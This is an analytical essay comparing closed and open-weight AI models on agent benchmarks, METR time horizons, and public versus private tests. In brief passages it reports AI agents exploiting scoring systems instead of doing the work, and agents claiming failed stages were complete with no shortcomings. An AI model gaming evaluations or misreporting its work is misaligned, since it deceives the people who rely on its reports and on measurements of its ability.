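|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 52.1 | 44.2 | 7.9 |
| Web pages and interfaces | 64.5 | 56.5 | 8.0 |
| Other code | 28.4 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| External tools | 61.8 | 37.7 | 24.2 |
| Server software | 42.9 | 17.1 | 25.8 |
| Research | 61.7 | 30.5 | 31.2 |

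All these scenarios involve long sequences of actions, yet the gap in research was about four times the gap in games. GLM-4.6 even beat GPT-5.2 at games, by 59.2% to 52.2%. Some categories are small, with only two scenarios for external tools and three for server software, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But if open models were generally weaker at multi-step work, the gaps should have been more even. The graders were closed models from Anthropic and Google, so they might have been biased towards closed models. However, their scores agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 50 tasks, which makes a large bias unlikely.

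AgencyBench also tested whether models could repair their work. When a result met less than 60% of the requirements, a model playing the user listed the failures and the agent tried again. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6 all had a pass rate of 28.1% with up to one round of feedback. With up to two rounds, GPT-5.2 rose to 53.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6 both rose to 37.5%. On average, the second round added 14 points for the closed models and 9 for the open-weight ones. This is some evidence that closed models are better at repair, but the two groups overlap a great deal. Among the open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking gained nearly 19 points and DeepSeek V3.2 none.

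The choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the choice of model. Li and colleagues reran ten of the scenarios with six models in three scaffolds. In the benchmark's own scaffold, the best closed model (GPT-5.2, at 57.4%) led the best open-weight model (Kimi K2 Thinking, at 50.5%) by 7 points. When each model used its best scaffold, the gap grew to 17 points, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 71.3% and MiniMax M2 at 54.4%. Opus 4.5 gained more than 20 points by moving to Anthropic's own agent software. A comparison in a common scaffold can therefore understate what customers get from a closed model. Open-weight models also gained from a change of scaffold. GLM-4.6 scored about 11 points higher in Anthropic's software than in the benchmark's.

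### Tasks that take hours or days

Newer benchmarks test more recent models on longer tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks, which range from repairing a climate-data program to advising on a company buyout. Models can earn partial credit on each task, and a task counts as solved if the model earns at least 95% of the available credit.

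GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks (48.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, solved 32 (41.6%). The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved 17 (22.1%), followed by Tencent's hy4 with 15 and GLM-5.3 with 12. GPT-6 Astra's odds of solving a task were about 3.3 times those of Kimi K3, close to the ratio on CAISI's hacking puzzles. The comparison included no Claude models. Some of the researchers work at Tencent, but two OpenAI models came first, so that affiliation would be a weak reason to doubt the result.

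Most of that lead came from 30 of the 77 tasks, in which the agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program does and has to write a new program that behaves the same way on cases it hasn't seen. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 18, while no other model solved more than 9. Kimi K3 therefore solved at least 8 of the other 47 tasks, compared with 13 for GPT-6 Astra and 14 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 trailed GPT-6 Astra by at least 50 percentage points on the 30 program-writing tasks and by at most 11 on the rest. On tasks about computer systems, performance and security, Kimi K3 had the highest average credit of any model.

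The time limit probably hurt some open-weight models. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 24 minutes, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's took 141. With a one-hour limit, V4 Pro would have come 13th instead of eighth. Some of this slowness comes from the servers running the model, since the time per step varied about sixfold between models. The original *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) stopped every run at 90 minutes, and the average run lasted 88.9, so most agents were still working when their time ran out. Comparing models by cost would also favour the open-weight ones, since at list prices GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task and Kimi K3 cost $32.

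Even three-hour runs are short compared with the projects in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose 20 tasks would each take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing software across many servers, in a different programming language. In June 2026, the researchers tested thirteen combinations of model and scaffold, including closed models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and open-weight ones such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. No combination solved as many as 30% of the tasks, so the measured gap between any two models is less than 30 points, even if one is much better than the other.

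*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reduces this problem by scoring each stage of a long project as well as the whole. The benchmark, from November 2026, has 69 software projects of 5 to 15 stages each. In one project, the agent writes software that runs programs in the language Lua 5.1, then upgrades it version by version to Lua 5.5. Each stage has a time limit of two to four hours and starts from the agent's code from the previous one. A model solves a project only if it passes every stage.

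Claude Opus 5.5 came first, solving 18.5% of projects and passing 56.8% of stages. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best model from a developer known for open weights, solving 6.5% of projects and passing 35.8% of stages. The ranking of the other models doesn't closely match the split between closed and open developers. GPT-6 Astra solved 6.9% of projects, about the same as DeepSeek's model, and xAI's Grok 4.7 came last with 1.4%. Each figure is uncertain by several percentage points.

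These results can be used to test the idea that errors compound. A typical project has eight stages. If stages were independent and equally hard, Opus 5.5 would solve 0.568⁸, or about 1.1%, of projects and DeepSeek's model about 0.03%, a fortyfold difference. Both models solved far more than that, and Opus 5.5 solved less than three times as many as DeepSeek's model. Successes and failures came in runs. Across all the models, agents passed 70% of the stages that followed a pass and only 14% of those that followed a failure. Some projects may be easier than others, and good early code helps in later stages. The gap between the two models was 21 points on single stages and 12 points on whole projects.

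Zeng and colleagues also found that agents rarely ran out of time. In 52% of failed stages, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. The two Claude models tested reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed stages, compared with at most 37% for any other model. Accurately assessing its own work helps an agent decide when to continue a long project, but the Claude models also often stopped with time left.

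### How fast open-weight models catch up

Each of these gaps was measured at one point in time, and even a large gap can close quickly. The best case for this comes from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published that August by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, because a test that separates models in one era is usually too easy in the next. For each era, it measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began it.

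A model's combined score is the plain average of its benchmark scores, each expressed as a percentage of the best score on that benchmark. The benchmarks in the first era covered school mathematics, trivia and short programming problems. Those in the second era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, were harder examinations. The four benchmarks in the third era test agents on command-line work, web research, customer service at a bank and software engineering.

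In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has roughly halved with each era. Open-weight models caught up faster when the benchmarks moved from exam questions to agent tasks, which is the opposite of what one would expect if agent work were especially hard for their developers to master.

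The halving depends on the choice of starting model, though. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the four agent benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis dates the era from Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. With GPT-5.2 as the model to beat, the time fell only from 8.5 months to 6. Three eras are also very few data points for a trend.

The six-month figure matches CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.2's overall lag, which was based on both single-turn and agent tests, so GLM-5.2 was no further behind in months on agent work than it was overall. This is compatible with the wide gaps in CAISI's table if closed models improved very quickly at agent work during those six months, while scores on science and mathematics questions had little room left to rise. GLM-5.2's composite score also supports this explanation, because the model had passed GPT-5.2 but by August averaged only 72% of the best score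 on each benchmark.

Kimi K3 did better still, scoring higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite. Fable 5 had been out for only about seven weeks when Moonshot published K3's weights in late July, so the lag on these agent tests was under seven weeks unless an older closed model had already beaten K3's score. On the more general Progress Index, Raschka puts K3's lag at release at 95 days. For this model, the gap looks smaller on agent benchmarks than on a general index, the opposite of what the hypothesis about long tasks predicts.

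Cloutier and colleagues warn against taking that result too literally. They still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model is better and partly because benchmarks are a poor proxy for real work. Developers can raise their scores on a public benchmark by training a model on imitations of its tasks. The composite also has only four parts, and Fable 5 isn't necessarily the strongest closed model on agent tasks. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K3 solved barely half as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available when SemiAnalysis made its comparison.

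Release dates may also make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are, if closed developers hold their models back for longer to test them. SemiAnalysis supposes that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, since OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days. This answers the claim that delays explain the faster catch-up, but open-weight models still lag further behind unreleased models than release dates show.

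### Open-weight models since September 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, has the strongest agent scores of any open-weight model so far. It is Kimi K3 with much more training by trial and error on practical tasks. Moonshot AI reports in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of demanding command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the best closed model in that comparison, scored 66.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. Claude's odds of success were only 3% higher than K3.1 Pro's.

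Outside testing also put K3.1 Pro near the top. On launch day, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had given it 55 on its Intelligence Index, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Willison noted that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. Amazon Ergo followed on 1 December, but Raschka puts its lag at release at 175 days, far longer than K3.1 Pro's.

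K3.1 Pro's other results are much less even. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary of the launch on a Korean forum for AI developers, identifies two tests where the model is far behind closed competitors. One is HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions that models answer without tools, where K3.1 Pro scored 39.4% against 65.8%. The other is ProgramBench, where an agent gets a program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a program that does the same thing. K3.1 Pro scored 31.5% on this test, against 65.0%.

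Measured in odds, the closed lead is about threefold on HLE-Diamond, a single-turn benchmark, and fourfold on ProgramBench, an agent benchmark. There is almost no lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also an agent benchmark. For this model, whether a test is single-turn or agentic does little to predict the size of the gap.

The kind of work may better predict the size of the gap. PortBench, ProgramBench and the reconstruction tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 all require an agent to write a program that reproduces the behaviour of an existing one, which is then tested on hidden cases. On each of them, the best closed models had at least four times the odds of success of the open-weight model in the comparison, although partial credit makes some of these ratios rough. This work requires a lot of checking, because a program can look finished and still behave wrongly in cases the agent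 never tried. But some closed models also did poorly on the reconstruction tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 each solved at most 9 of the 30, as did every open-weight model.

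## How large is the gap in task time horizon?

The gap on an agent benchmark depends heavily on the tasks chosen. METR's time horizons are one way to express it in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) focuses on task length because AI agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

If open-weight models have more of that trouble than closed ones, they should lag further behind in time horizon than on single-turn tests. But METR's list of measurements up to May 2026 includes only eight open-weight models, the latest from November 2025. The six most recent were three to seven months behind the closed frontier when they came out, which is not clearly longer than their lag on other tests.

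### How METR measures a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). METR estimates the length of tasks without reliable human times (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

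METR then puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Each run has a limit on time and tokens. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring system instead of doing the work, and METR corrects those scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has the same S-shape as in item response theory, but the logarithm of human time takes the place of an estimated difficulty:

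P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives 50%. The success rate is 80% when β × log₂(h ÷ t) equals ln 4, or about 1.39. The curve, unlike the half-life model, doesn't depend on a theory of why longer tasks are harder.

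In METR's data from June 2025, OpenAI's o3 has a time horizon of 92 minutes at a 50% success rate and 20 minutes at 80%. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1-0528 has horizons of 31 minutes and 3.8 minutes. According to the formula, o3 should complete 44% of two-hour tasks and R1-0528 should complete 29%. Their average scores across METR's tasks were 65.4% and 53.8%, so a threefold gap in the 50% horizon corresponded to a gap of less than 12 points in average score.

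A time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times have little background on each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

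A model with a two-hour horizon can have a success rate well above or below 50% on individual two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original tests. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Open-weight models beside closed ones

In June 2025, METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous capabilities as frontier models from late 2024. METR later added OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

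The table compares each of these models with the closed model that had the longest measured horizon among those already released. The horizons are in minutes, at 50% success, and come from METR's original set of tasks. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's horizon.

| Open-weight model | Released | Horizon | Leading closed model | Horizon | Ratio | Lag in months |
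|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 | GPT-4o | 9.2 | 4.1 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sept 2024 | 5.2 | o1-preview | 22 | 4.3 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 18 | o1 | 39 | 2.1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 27 | o1 | 39 | 1.5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 2.3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 | o3 | 92 | 3.0 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 45 | Grok 4 | 109 | 2.4 | 5 |
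| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 | 138 | 2.4 | 7 |

The two Qwen models were more than a year behind closed models, and the lag fell to about three months with DeepSeek-V3. The lag then grew during 2025, but the ratio between closed and open models' time horizons had no steady trend.

The ratios also depend on when the models are compared. GPT-5 came out in the same month as gpt-oss-120b, with a horizon three times as long. In the month Kimi K2 Thinking came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 173 minutes, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes. Within weeks, the lead of closed models over Kimi K2 Thinking had grown from a factor of 2.4 to 5.

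Some closed models barely led open ones. METR measured a time horizon of only 39 minutes for the June 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform*. DeepSeek-R1-0528, released at about the same time, had a horizon of 31 minutes. The threefold lead over R1-0528 was therefore specific to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4 had a horizon of 86 minutes.

The gap was wider at 80% success than at 50% for some models but not for others. At 80%, o3's horizon was 5.4 times as long as R1-0528's, compared with 3 times at 50%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon was 32 minutes, while secondary accounts of METR's results put Kimi K2 Thinking's at either 12 or 15 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was therefore 2.1 to 2.7 times as long at 80%, slightly less than the threefold ratio at 50%.

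### From months to hours

The ratio of horizons implied by a lag is 2^(lag ÷ doubling time), as in the earlier example based on Mozilla's trends. The formula uses only the closed models' doubling time, and estimates of it have fallen. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024. The most recent figure is 3.6 months, from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), an account of METR's November 2026 update.

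| Doubling time | Ratio at a 4-month lag | At 8 months | At 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months (models since 2023) | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 2.2 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 2.9 months (models since 2024) | 2.6 | 6.8 | 10.9 |

If the lag in months stays the same, the difference in hours grows. With a four-month lag and a doubling time of 4.3 months, the best open-weight model has a horizon of about 31 minutes when the best closed model has a horizon of one hour. When the closed horizon reaches 40 hours, the open-weight horizon is 21 hours, a difference of 19 hours.

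The ratio in this example is constant, but it would grow if closed models improved faster. With an eight-month lag, shortening the doubling time from 4.3 to 2.9 months raises the ratio from 3.6 to 6.8. A widening gap in horizons therefore does not prove that open-weight developers have fallen further behind in time.

The speed of open-weight progress is much harder to estimate. In Mozilla's fit, the open-weight horizon grew faster than the closed one, but in METR's data the growth rate depends on the starting point. The open-weight horizon doubled every 3.6 months on average from Qwen2-72B to Kimi K2 Thinking. From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2 Thinking, it doubled only every 6.3 months, while the horizon of the best available closed model doubled every 5.7 months. Most of the apparent catching up came from the jump between Qwen's models and DeepSeek's in 2024.

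### How precise are the horizons?

METR's confidence intervals are wide, running from 13 to 64 minutes for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and from 46 to 169 minutes for o3. They mostly reflect uncertainty about which tasks METR happened to include. Both models attempted the same tasks, and an easier selection would have raised both horizons, so the ratio between the horizons is probably known more precisely than either horizon. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't mean that the models might well be equal.

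The same applies to errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without treating those times as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Errors that shift all models by a similar factor matter for a claim that an open-weight model has a one-hour horizon, but much less for a claim that a closed model's horizon is three times as long.

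Comparisons across versions of the test are less reliable. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and changed the software that runs them. Its published estimates for o3, an unchanged model, range from 78 to 121 minutes across these versions. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that range equals 2.7 months of progress, nearly as much as the shortest lags in the table. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Comparing the new figure with Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes on the old tasks would raise the ratio from 2.4 to 3.7, even though neither model changed.

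That mistake is easy to make because there are no open-weight results on the new tasks to use instead. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, and its comparison of old and new horizons includes no open-weight model on the new tasks. One reason it left models out was that they had been far from the frontier at release. All the models it added from February to May 2026 were closed.

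Equal ratios between time horizons can also reflect unequal differences in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models, instead of assuming, as METR does, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

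Nearly all the early open-weight results fall in this flat range, where small differences in success rates could have changed a model's horizon substantially. The increase from Qwen2.5-72B's 5 minutes to DeepSeek-V3's 18 may therefore have required only a modest gain in ability. Each doubling is harder to achieve between DeepSeek-R1-0528's 31 minutes and o3's 92, so o3's lead may represent a larger difference in ability than o1-preview's lead over Qwen2.5-72B, even though the ratio is smaller (3.0 instead of 4.3).

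### Were the open-weight models tested fairly?

METR's testing could have made open-weight models look worse than they are in two ways. First, METR spent only about one working day trying to get the best performance from each of the six DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It warned that a different scaffold might have improved their performance substantially. Second, METR limited the number of tokens the models could use. This worried it less, because its preliminary analysis suggested that only Qwen2.5-72B would have gained much from a higher limit.

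The other is model hosting. METR keeps many of its tasks private, so it needs a provider that runs the open-weight model correctly and stores none of the data. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it used Novita AI. Outside hosts sometimes introduce hard-to-detect faults that slightly lower a model's performance, so someone who runs the weights on well-configured hardware might get a longer horizon than METR measured. This risk is lower for closed models because their developers normally run them.

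The choice of tasks could also favour closed models. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the measure, notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so solving one or two more would raise a model's horizon significantly. It adds that most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, skills that OpenAI had openly targeted in training its Codex models. DeepSeek or Moonshot could raise their horizons by training on similar tasks, so part of the closed lead in the table may come from the choice of training material rather than general superiority at long work.

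Even a fair test of this kind would cover a narrow range of work. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons were very different, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

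Data from two closed developers suggest that time horizons are far shorter on everyday work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of messiness. There are no matching figures for open-weight models, so it is unclear whether their horizons would shrink more or less than those of closed models on such work.

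### What has happened since the last open-weight measurement?

By early 2026, the test was becoming too easy to measure closed models accurately. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded task set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Because the closed horizon was uncertain, even a new open-weight result would have given only a rough ratio between closed and open models.

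METR published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The update also includes work that a computer can't check, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Neither account gives a horizon for an open-weight model.

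The lag formula can only give a range for the missing figure. If the closed horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, an open-weight model would have a horizon of about 19 hours at a lag of four months, 9 hours at eight months and 6 hours at ten. The estimates for Kimi K3.1 Pro and its nearest rivals therefore vary by a factor of three depending on the lag, which nobody has measured on these tasks.

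By Epoch AI's rough conversion, Mozilla's five-point gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September would make the open-weight horizon half as long as the closed one, in line with a lag of about four months. This estimate can't show whether open-weight models do worse on long tasks than on short ones, because the conversion from a general index to hours is based on the assumption that they don't.

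### Is the lag longer than on single-turn tests?

One comparison in METR's data is evidence against a longer lag on multi-step tasks than on exams. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, 4.3 months after the closed model o1-preview. Its time horizon was 27 minutes and o1-preview's was 22, though the difference is well within the uncertainty. On the exam questions that SemiAnalysis used for the same era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview.

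Later models give some support to the opposite view. The lag in METR's data grew from three months for DeepSeek-R1 to about seven for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's average lag in overall capability was three months from January 2023 to October 2025. But Epoch AI's average uses its lenient counting rule, while the lags in METR's data start from the first closed model with even a slightly higher estimate. A similarly strict rule raised Epoch AI's lag for early 2026 from four months to six, so much of the apparent difference could come from the counting rule.

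The data are too limited to establish that the lag is longer in time horizon than on single-turn benchmarks. Since the start of 2025, they cover only five open-weight models from three developers, and a change of one or two months in a single result would alter the trend. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro and several closed models on METR's new tasks, with comparable elicitation and a reliable host, would provide a current measurement. Also running the same models on unsaturated, non-public single-turn questions would show whether the lag is longer on long tasks.

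## Is task length the cause, or are the agent tests newer, harder and less public?

Agent benchmarks differ from single-turn ones in more than the number of steps. They are often newer and harder, and some keep their tasks secret. Most of the single-turn tests on which open-weight models appear to match closed ones are public, and the best models now get nearly every question right. Open-weight models might therefore appear to match closed ones on these tests because the questions are old, easy and public, and task length might have little to do with the gap on agent benchmarks.

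Both explanations predict a small gap on old public exams and a large one on new, secret agent tests. They disagree about two other kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Gap if length is the cause | Gap if age, ease and publicity are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Old, public, single-turn | small | small |
| Hard, held-out, single-turn | small | large |
| Public agent benchmark | large | small |
| New, held-out agent benchmark | large | large |

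A fair comparison has to measure the gap in odds of success or months of lag, because a gap in points shrinks as scores approach the maximum. Neither explanation fully fits the results so far, but the results on hard, held-out tests with short tasks are strong evidence that task length is not the whole cause.

### Public and private tests

The broadest comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, was posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 and uses about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. In both groups, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

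The method sets a mark at every five percentage points on each benchmark and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a mark and the first open-weight model reaching it. Suppose the best closed score rises from 38% to 52% in January, and the best open-weight score rises from 36% to 47% in July. The open-weight model has reached the 40% and 45% marks six months after the closed model. Both marks involve the same two models, so they count as one data point of six months, dated July. The 50% mark doesn't count until an open-weight model reaches it.

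Task length can't explain most of the difference between the two groups, because only one of the private benchmarks, METR's time horizons, measures long agent tasks. The others include two levels of FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles, a set of reasoning questions, a test of reading long texts and some short machine-learning exercises. The public group, which has the shorter lag, also includes an agent benchmark, Terminal-Bench.

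The analysis also sorted the benchmarks by type of skill. The lag was longest in reasoning, but that could be because all three reasoning benchmarks are private. The categories had too few data points for a proper comparison.

The first model to reach a mark has often had a lucky run, and most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones. The closed group therefore gets more chances to cross a mark early, which makes the lag look longer. The estimate could also be biased by decisions about which crossings to keep when a benchmark had no result for an important model. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those decisions, and the human analysts overruled it in some cases to keep more data. Leaving out marks that no open-weight model has reached doesn't bias the estimate, because the analysis dates each gap to the release of the open-weight model that closed it.

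Some of the private tests are only partly private. ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles may have reached a few outside companies during testing. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, can see 28 of the 48 problems in its hardest tier. Such access would help closed models and exaggerate how far open models lag on private tests. But one early check found no sign of an advantage, as GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and five of the 20 it couldn't.

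Faulty hosting by outside providers, already a concern in METR's tests, could also exaggerate the lag on private tests. The difference of about four months between private and public tests is therefore uncertain, though only a large bias would remove it.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a similar difference for a single model. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and about eight months behind on CAISI's own suite. CAISI classes two of the tests in its suite, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, as held-out. The last two columns of the table below give each closed model's odds of success divided by V4 Pro's.

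| Test | Type | Held-out | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6's odds ratio | GPT-5.5's odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | single-turn | no | 90% | 91% | 96% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| FrontierScience | single-turn | no | 74% | 72% | 79% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | agent | no | 74% | 79% | 81% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | agent | no | 32% | 46% | 71% | 1.8 | 5.2 |
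| ARC-AGI-2 | single-turn | yes | 46% | 63% | 79% | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| PortBench | agent | yes | 44% | 60% | 78% | 1.9 | 4.5 |

For both closed models, the ratios on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench are almost identical, although ARC-AGI-2 consists of short puzzles and PortBench of long sessions with tools. The ratios are much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a public agent benchmark. This is the pattern to expect if secrecy or difficulty matters more than length.

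The hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond fit this pattern less well. CAISI took them from a training platform run by Arizona State University and doesn't class them as held-out, yet GPT-5.5 had its largest lead on them. DeepSeek's report left them out, as it did the two held-out tests. A developer can make its model look better by leaving out unfavourable results, even if it hasn't trained the model on any benchmark.

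Six tests are also too few to separate the effect of secrecy from that of difficulty. V4 Pro scored below 50% on all three tests with consistently wide gaps and at least 74% on the others. Benchmarks differ in slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability, and the original ARC-AGI has a steep slope on Epoch AI's index. If ARC-AGI-2 is as steep, part of its gap comes from the test's slope.

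The eight-month figure also depends on CAISI's weighting. CAISI weights five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. Of the nine benchmarks it reported for V4 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles would each count for a fifth of the total and PortBench for a tenth. Half the weight would fall on these three tests, where V4 Pro did worst. CAISI chose its suite before seeing the results, so it can't have picked tests to make V4 Pro look bad, but a different reasonable suite could have given a lag several months longer or shorter.

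### Hard questions with one answer

The effect of making single questions harder is clearer in mathematics. On competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored within two points of GPT-5.5. But on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. A closed model scoring 90% would have about 14 times Kimi K3's odds of solving a problem.

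Kimi K3's lag also varied with the type of test in a way that task length doesn't explain. It was shortest on the index with the most agent work and longest on mathematics questions. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the weight. On a preliminary estimate of the Epoch Capabilities Index, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, it still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

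FrontierMath is only partly a test of single answers. Our World in Data explains that models can run Python programs while they work, and that many problems would take a specialist hours or days. Such a problem has one question and one answer, but it is still a long-horizon task in the sense that it would take a person hours of connected work. A wide gap on FrontierMath therefore shows that single-turn tests can reveal large differences, but the length of the reasoning may still matter.

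The same reservation applies to the widest gap. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours, and published the problems and human solutions only afterwards. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems with one query each, for $36 in total. A system built on Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none, and each of its submissions contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already more than nine months old. Giving the open-weight model many steps and a large budget did not make up for its weakness at mathematics. However, the known solutions were up to 12 pages long, so the answers required long chains of reasoning.

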